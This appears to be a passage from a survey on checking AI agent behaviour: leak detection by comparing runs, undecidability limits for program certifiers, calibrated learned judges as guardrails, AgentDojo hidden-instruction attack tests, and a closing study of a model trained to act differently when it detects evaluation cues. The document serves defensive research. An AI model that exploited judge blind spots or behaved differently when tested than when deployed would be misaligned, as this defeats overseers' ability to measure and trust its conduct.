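| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the six others | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The numbers in the first column are low because a judge that sees only one run has no evidence of the leak. The last column shows that most of these models can recognise the leak when given the right pair of runs, although Llama-4-Maverick missed almost half. Every pair in that column contained a leak, so the results do not show how often the judges would object to a harmless pair.

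Pandey and colleagues reviewed the published designs of six existing guard systems for agents and found none that compares runs. They also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task and found no leak in 80 runs. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but when they read the outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots with both calendars and that their software had counted a difference in wording. An auditor therefore has to choose α carefully, because a definition that includes irrelevant details produces false alarms.

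Designers can also prevent this leak by withholding the reasons from the assistant. If it writes its offers from a calendar that shows only free and busy times, two calendars with the same times look identical to it, so its offers cannot depend on the reasons. The assistant becomes less useful, since it can no longer avoid a slot just after a stressful interview.

### Programs that no checker can certify in advance

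The limits so far apply to monitors that watch a run. A checker that reads a program before it runs can reason about all its possible runs, so it may be able to prove the program never leaks anything. The Scala compiler in TACIT works this way. But no checker can do this for every program in a general programming language. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, derives this limit from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

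Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. G runs forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". If we run G on its own code, G does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

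We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one could, we would run it alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually finish. That would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

Now suppose that a sound checker eventually certified every program that never deletes a certain database. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program with two steps:

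1. Run M on w without any visible effect.
2. If M stops, delete the database.

The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. A checker that certified every safe program and no unsafe ones could therefore confirm that M runs forever on w in every case where it does, which no procedure can do. So every sound checker must fail to certify some safe programs, even with no limit on its running time.

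An ordinary-looking program can raise the same difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and deletes the database if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run of any practical length would find nothing wrong. A sound checker could certify the program only by proving the conjecture.

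Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given sound checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and deletes the database if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and delete the database, so a sound checker could not have accepted it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. In tests with four simple checkers, this program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker.

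These proofs concern certification before a program runs. A run-time monitor can still enforce the rule about the database by blocking the deletion when the program attempts it, without predicting anything. However, the program may already have done half its work by then.

For other rules, observing the program does not help either. Suppose a program's published output must not depend on a secret. If two runs with different secrets publish different numbers in the same position, the program has leaked. But if one run has published a number and the other has published nothing yet, the second may just be slower. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance with this rule, or every violation. The same is true of the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

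### A time limit on every program

If every program has to stop after T steps, a checker can decide whether it is safe by running it in a sandbox for T steps. This raises the question of whether a checker that reads the code can be faster and still always be right. Pérez-Acle proves that it cannot, by writing a program that

1. runs the checker on the program's own code;
2. deletes the database if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe".

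If the checker gives its verdict before the time limit, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. Finite memory does not help much, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states and may pass through a large share of them before it repeats one.

Pérez-Acle tested this with eight checkers and eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Each checker had to judge the program written against it. The checker that simulated the full time limit was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

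Programs written without regard to the checker rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if nothing bad happened. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the test passed 30.2% when it ran for 8 steps, 2.9% for 16 steps and 0.2% for 32 steps. With 128 steps or more, it caught every unsafe program, regardless of length. These percentages exclude programs whose correct classification was unknown.

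Longer tests still made errors on the confidentiality rule. From 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. For tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps, Pérez-Acle traced all these errors to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for different secrets, so one run has published more than the other wherever the test stops.

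The results for random programs are encouraging for code with accidental faults, but not for code from a language model that has learned to exploit the checker's errors.

### Certifying a useful subset

A checker does not have to certify every safe program to be useful. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that users need. The checker should certify a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

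The checker then accepts every program the users need and no unsafe program, and it may accept or reject any other safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some algorithm decides membership in a set A between O and P.

Several systems in use take this approach. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, the host system accepts only programs that come with a proof of safety. The Ethereum blockchain gives every transaction a limited budget of computation, so questions about a transaction's execution only concern runs of bounded length.

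The number of false blocks depends on how crude the subset is. Pérez-Acle enumerated small program models with three to five states and applied a very simple check, which accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. This check accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. More thorough methods did better on a different collection, all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, proving a verdict for 98.2% of them on the rule against a forbidden operation. For confidentiality, they proved a verdict for only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known.

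### Rules that a program can analyse

Designers face a similar choice when they decide what a rule language can express. Before using a set of rules, they may want to check whether the rules can ever block anything. This could reveal an accidentally empty rule, like the one Dafny accepted in Moon and Varshney's test.

Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of rules if the language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. A designer could therefore write a rule that blocks an action exactly when some simulated program stops, so the analysis would have to solve the halting problem.

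The analysis becomes possible in a more limited language. Counters can only go up, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, never with each other. Each counter belongs either to one key, such as a recipient, or to a fixed list of totals. The daily cap shows why these restrictions help:

- Once a total exceeds €1,000, its exact value no longer matters. If amounts are in whole euros, the analysis needs only the values from 0 to 1,001, where 1,001 stands for everything above the cap.
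- All recipients have the same rule and separate counters. If any recipient's total can exceed the cap, the analysis can find a violation by following just one.

The analysis therefore has a finite number of cases to search. It soon reaches one in which payments of €600 and €500 to one recipient would break the cap, so the rule can block something. For larger sets of rules, Ray proves that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the search may still take a very long time.

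This limited language can express spending caps, daily call limits, and rules such as "no access before authentication" and "no messages after the user withdraws permission". It cannot express a budget that rises again after a refund, because its counters never go down. A run-time checker can still enforce such a budget with one addition or subtraction per transaction, but Ray's guarantee about the analysis no longer applies.

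## Rules that depend on meaning

Spending caps and call limits use terms that a program can compute, but many other rules do not. If a company forbids its assistant to email personal data to any address outside an approved list, a program can look up the address, but no fixed formula can determine whether the text contains personal data. A pattern that blocks long numbers would catch a phone number, but it would also block a harmless order number and let through "the woman in flat 3 has started chemotherapy". Rules against misleading answers are even harder to check. If an agent pays €290 instead of the €920 a tenant owes in rent, "Your payment went through" is true, but it misleads a tenant who takes it to mean that the rent is paid.

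"Contains personal data" and "misleads the reader" are semantic predicates, which are conditions on an action that depend on what the action means. A person who reads the email in its context can usually decide whether it breaks the rule. Nobody can tell from one email how often the assistant makes mistakes on new inputs, or what goal it pursues. These are properties of the whole policy, and judging them requires a different kind of evidence.

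### How far people agree

The same text can be acceptable in one email and a violation in another. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may need to share to arrange a delivery but not to ask for product support. The theory of contextual integrity describes each flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions of sharing. Barth and colleagues translated privacy norms from legislation into temporal logic formulas, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) recounts. A checker can enforce such formulas, but someone must supply the norms and classify each piece of information.

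People do not always classify the same case the same way. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and initially agreed on 85.5%. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged the safety of 84 agent actions and all agreed on 70. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people's views of what violates privacy vary with their experiences and preferences.

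A language model can judge these rules more reliably when it is asked a narrower question. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave a model a written list of protected details for each task and asked which of them an agent had leaked. The model agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 details, which the paper attributes largely to the clear lists. With such a list, the model only has to recognise the details on it, because a person has already decided what is private.

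### A learned judge inside a fixed rule

A learned judge, usually a language model, can supply the missing predicate. It reads the proposed email and returns a score s between 0 and 1, and the checker blocks the email if

the recipient is not on the approved list and s ≥ θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. The rule has not changed, and engineers can freeze the judge so that it does not change either. But the trusted base now contains a neural network that nobody can read in full, and the checker is no longer sound because the judge can give a violation a low score.

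Two numbers describe the judge's errors at a given threshold:

- The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the checker allows.
- The false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks.

Suppose a judge has scored twenty emails to unapproved addresses. The ten that contain personal data scored 0.20, 0.45, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.95. The ten harmless ones scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.25, 0.30, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.77.

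| Threshold θ | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 50% |

Plotting these pairs gives the judge's trade-off curve, or ROC curve. Moving the threshold only moves the checker along this curve. Neyman and Pearson showed that there is a best possible curve for any given information, and Ray applies their result to agents. No other use of the same information gives fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. A checker reaches this curve by blocking whenever the information is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action.

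Additional information can lower the curve. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge given only the call cannot distinguish them. When also given the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and scored both calls equally in the other 108.

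The share of blocked emails that are violations depends on how common violations are, as well as on the error rates. If one email in 1,000 violates the rule and both error rates are 20%, then out of 100,000 emails the checker stops 80 violations and 19,980 harmless messages. Overall accuracy can also obscure misses because it combines them with false alarms. *CI-Work* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether an agent's output had used sensitive information. The judge matched the human consensus in 88% of cases, but in 38 of the 43 mismatches it had missed a use that people found.

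### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

The designers can choose θ by calibration. They collect n violating actions that people have labelled, have the judge score them, and set a target τ for the miss rate. Conformal calibration then takes

k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets θ to the k-th lowest of the n scores. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

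The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new violation and the n labelled ones are equally likely to appear in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The checker misses the new violation only if the violation's score is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most τ. Ties can only reduce the probability of a miss. The guarantee does not depend on how the judge works or how good it is.

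A poor judge can therefore meet the target, but only with a low threshold and many false blocks. Having too few examples also leads to false blocks. With 17 violations, setting the threshold at the lowest score still gives a miss probability of 1/18, or 5.6%. For a 5% target, k is then zero, and the only way to meet the target is to block everything. The sample must contain at least 19 violations for this target to be usable.

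A run with many actions needs more data. To keep the probability of any miss in 20 actions below 5% with Ray's method, the designers set a target of 5%/20 = 0.25% for each action, which requires at least 399 labelled violations. They can also calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest-scoring violation in each. This avoids dividing the target by 20, but the new run must then be exchangeable with the labelled runs.

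The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. With 99 examples and no ties, the true miss rate exceeds 7% for about one set in six. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence. Its judges answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no threshold to adjust, and the method chooses among differently worded instructions to the judge. It tests each wording on held-out attacks and computes an upper limit on its miss rate. Among the wordings whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

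If one wording misses none of m attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which falls below 5% at m = 59. Choosing among ten wordings requires a stricter limit for each, because one of them may do well by luck, so the required m rises to 104. Jawad and colleagues report that the selected wordings consistently stayed within the target on new examples in tests on four datasets.

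An average over all actions can hide a high miss rate on one kind of field. Suppose a checker misses 1% of violations in message texts and 41% of violations in recipient fields. If 90% of violations are in the texts, the overall miss rate is only 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field, and pools high-risk kinds that it cannot certify individually. Its limit applies to the share of all fields that are both violating and allowed, not to the share of violations that are missed. If only 2% of the fields are violations, a checker that allows everything still meets a 5% limit.

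Exchangeability fails when the company starts using the assistant for new tasks, or when retraining changes the violations it proposes. A calibration done on ordinary inputs does not hold for adversarial ones. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the annotators wrongly marked a kind of disclosure as harmless, the measured miss rate does not count disclosures of that kind that get through.

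### Twenty-three judges on the same items

Ray's July 2026 experiments show how large the drawbacks of calibration can be. Twenty-three judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other.

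At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything because each half of the sample contained only 17 or 18 violations. At a 10% target, k was 1, so a single low-scoring attack set the threshold. At that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, Ray's reference judge, had a miss rate of 1% and a false-block rate of 78%. At a 20% target, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data did not confirm that it met the target.

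The judges also differed in how well they separated attacks from user requests. The probability that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. The items were instructions without the tool calls or the preceding conversation, so these figures may not apply to a judge that reads a complete record.

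The judge's quality made a large difference on a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls. At a 10% target, a judge with half a billion parameters blocked everything, one with 3 billion blocked 58% of compliant calls, and one with 7 billion blocked 3%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in this set and 46% of the AgentDojo attacks. Its false-block rates were 9% and 10%, respectively. A judge's error rates therefore have to be measured on the kind of violation that the rule is meant to prevent.

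### Blocking changes the next proposal

These tests score a fixed list of items. In use, an agent reacts to a refusal by trying another tool, rewording the call or giving up, so the checker's decisions affect the proposals that it later has to judge. Ray ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through 949 AgentDojo episodes with an attack in each, first without a gate and then with each of two judges acting as one:

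| | No gate | 7-billion judge, θ = 0.7 | 3-billion judge, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, mainly because it blocked most of the agent's actions. In the 560 episodes with office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across all tasks, the lighter gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

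Some attacks succeeded only because of a gate. In a repeat of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A refusal can lead the agent to make a different harmful call. A test on recorded runs cannot show this because the recorded agent never received the refusal.

Ray also proves that no analysis of unblocked runs and judge scores can always predict how much a checker will hinder an agent. Consider two agents whose first proposal is a violation with probability 0.2, and a judge that gives every proposal the same score. If the checker allows the first proposal, both agents follow it with a harmless one, so their unblocked runs look exactly alike. After a block, agent A still proposes something harmless, but agent B's next proposal is a violation with probability 0.5.

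A checker that must never miss has to block each agent's first proposal, and each of these blocks is false with probability 0.8. It can then allow A's second proposal but must block B's, which adds 0.5 to B's expected number of false blocks. The expected total is therefore 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Engineers have to run the agents with the checker in place to find this difference.

When refusals matter, a fixed threshold may also be the wrong kind of checker. In another of Ray's models, the first proposal gets a high score with probability 0.4 and a low score otherwise. It is a violation in 80% of cases if the score is high and 20% if it is low. A blocked agent tries again, and its second proposal always gets the same low score, but is a violation in 60% of cases after a high first score and 2% after a low one. If at most 5% of runs may end in a violation, the best checker that uses the first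 score when judging the second proposal blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, while the best fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

Feedback from the checker also complicates calibration, because violations collected from unblocked runs may not be exchangeable with those an agent proposes after a refusal. Engineers can collect new examples with the checker running, but if they then change the threshold, the agent's proposals may change again.

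### Error rates and goals

Suppose an assistant misleads its users in one answer out of 200. Checking a single answer can't reveal this 0.5% rate. The rate depends on the policy and on the questions people ask, so the same assistant can have a different rate next month. Engineers can estimate it from a random sample of answers if they can judge whether each one misleads. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) defines a policy's risk separately for testing and for deployment, as the expected harm of its actions in each setting. The two risks can differ greatly if the policy reacts to signs that it is being tested.

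A policy's goal is harder to establish than its error rate. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what testers can infer about it from behaviour. He calls two hypotheses about a policy's goals or norms normatively indistinguishable under a test if they predict the same probabilities for everything the testers can observe. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers observe only a finite set of possible interactions.
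- A policy may respond to cues that tend to accompany testing, such as the wording of a prompt.
- Two policies with different goals act identically in every interaction in this set, but differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the probability of the testers' inputs multiplied by the probability of the policy's responses, averaged over the cues. Both factors are the same for the two policies, so every record is equally likely under either, and no analysis of the test results can distinguish between them.

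The proof is correct, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because a test cannot tell apart two policies that never differ in it. The cart's 10,000 successful runs had the same limitation. The proof also does not need the cues, since it would hold for two policies that ignored them. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether pairs of policies that the test cannot tell apart are likely to arise, and whether better tests would separate them.

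Santos-Grueiro's simulated example shows that a policy can pass tests by relying on a cue that is often missing in deployment. An agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but are present only half the time in deployment. One policy always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

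More tests with guardrails would not have revealed the difference, but tests on a few random layouts from deployment would have. Given ten such layouts, the switching policy would pass all ten only about once in 750 attempts. The problem in this example is that the tests were unlike deployment, which testers can correct if they know which cue matters.

They can also try to remove cues without identifying them all. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound on how much a policy's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment:

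V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I measures how much the policy's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005 nats, a unit of information, V is at most 0.1. If the observations reveal the setting completely, I is about 0.69 nats and the bound on V exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. Even a small V does not rule out rare disasters, because an action taken in one deployment run out of a million barely changes the probabilities.

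To show that a language model can contain such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new requests with the same announcements, the model chose the right label every time. When he reworded the announcements, it was right in 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and all but one of the valid labels were "refuse". The model had apparently learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested.

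The experiment shows that a policy of this kind can exist. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simpler policies without a switch. This answer is less convincing because his training data rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment does not test whether a switch would develop when the data does not reward it.

He suggests adding evidence from inside the network, such as its activations, which could distinguish two policies that compute the same actions in different ways. He does not claim that current tools can do this reliably.

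A shield that keeps the agent off the lava would work equally well for both policies in the grid, but a learned judge offers less protection. If a policy acts differently after testing, the violations it proposes may differ from those used to calibrate the judge, in which case the measured miss rate no longer applies.
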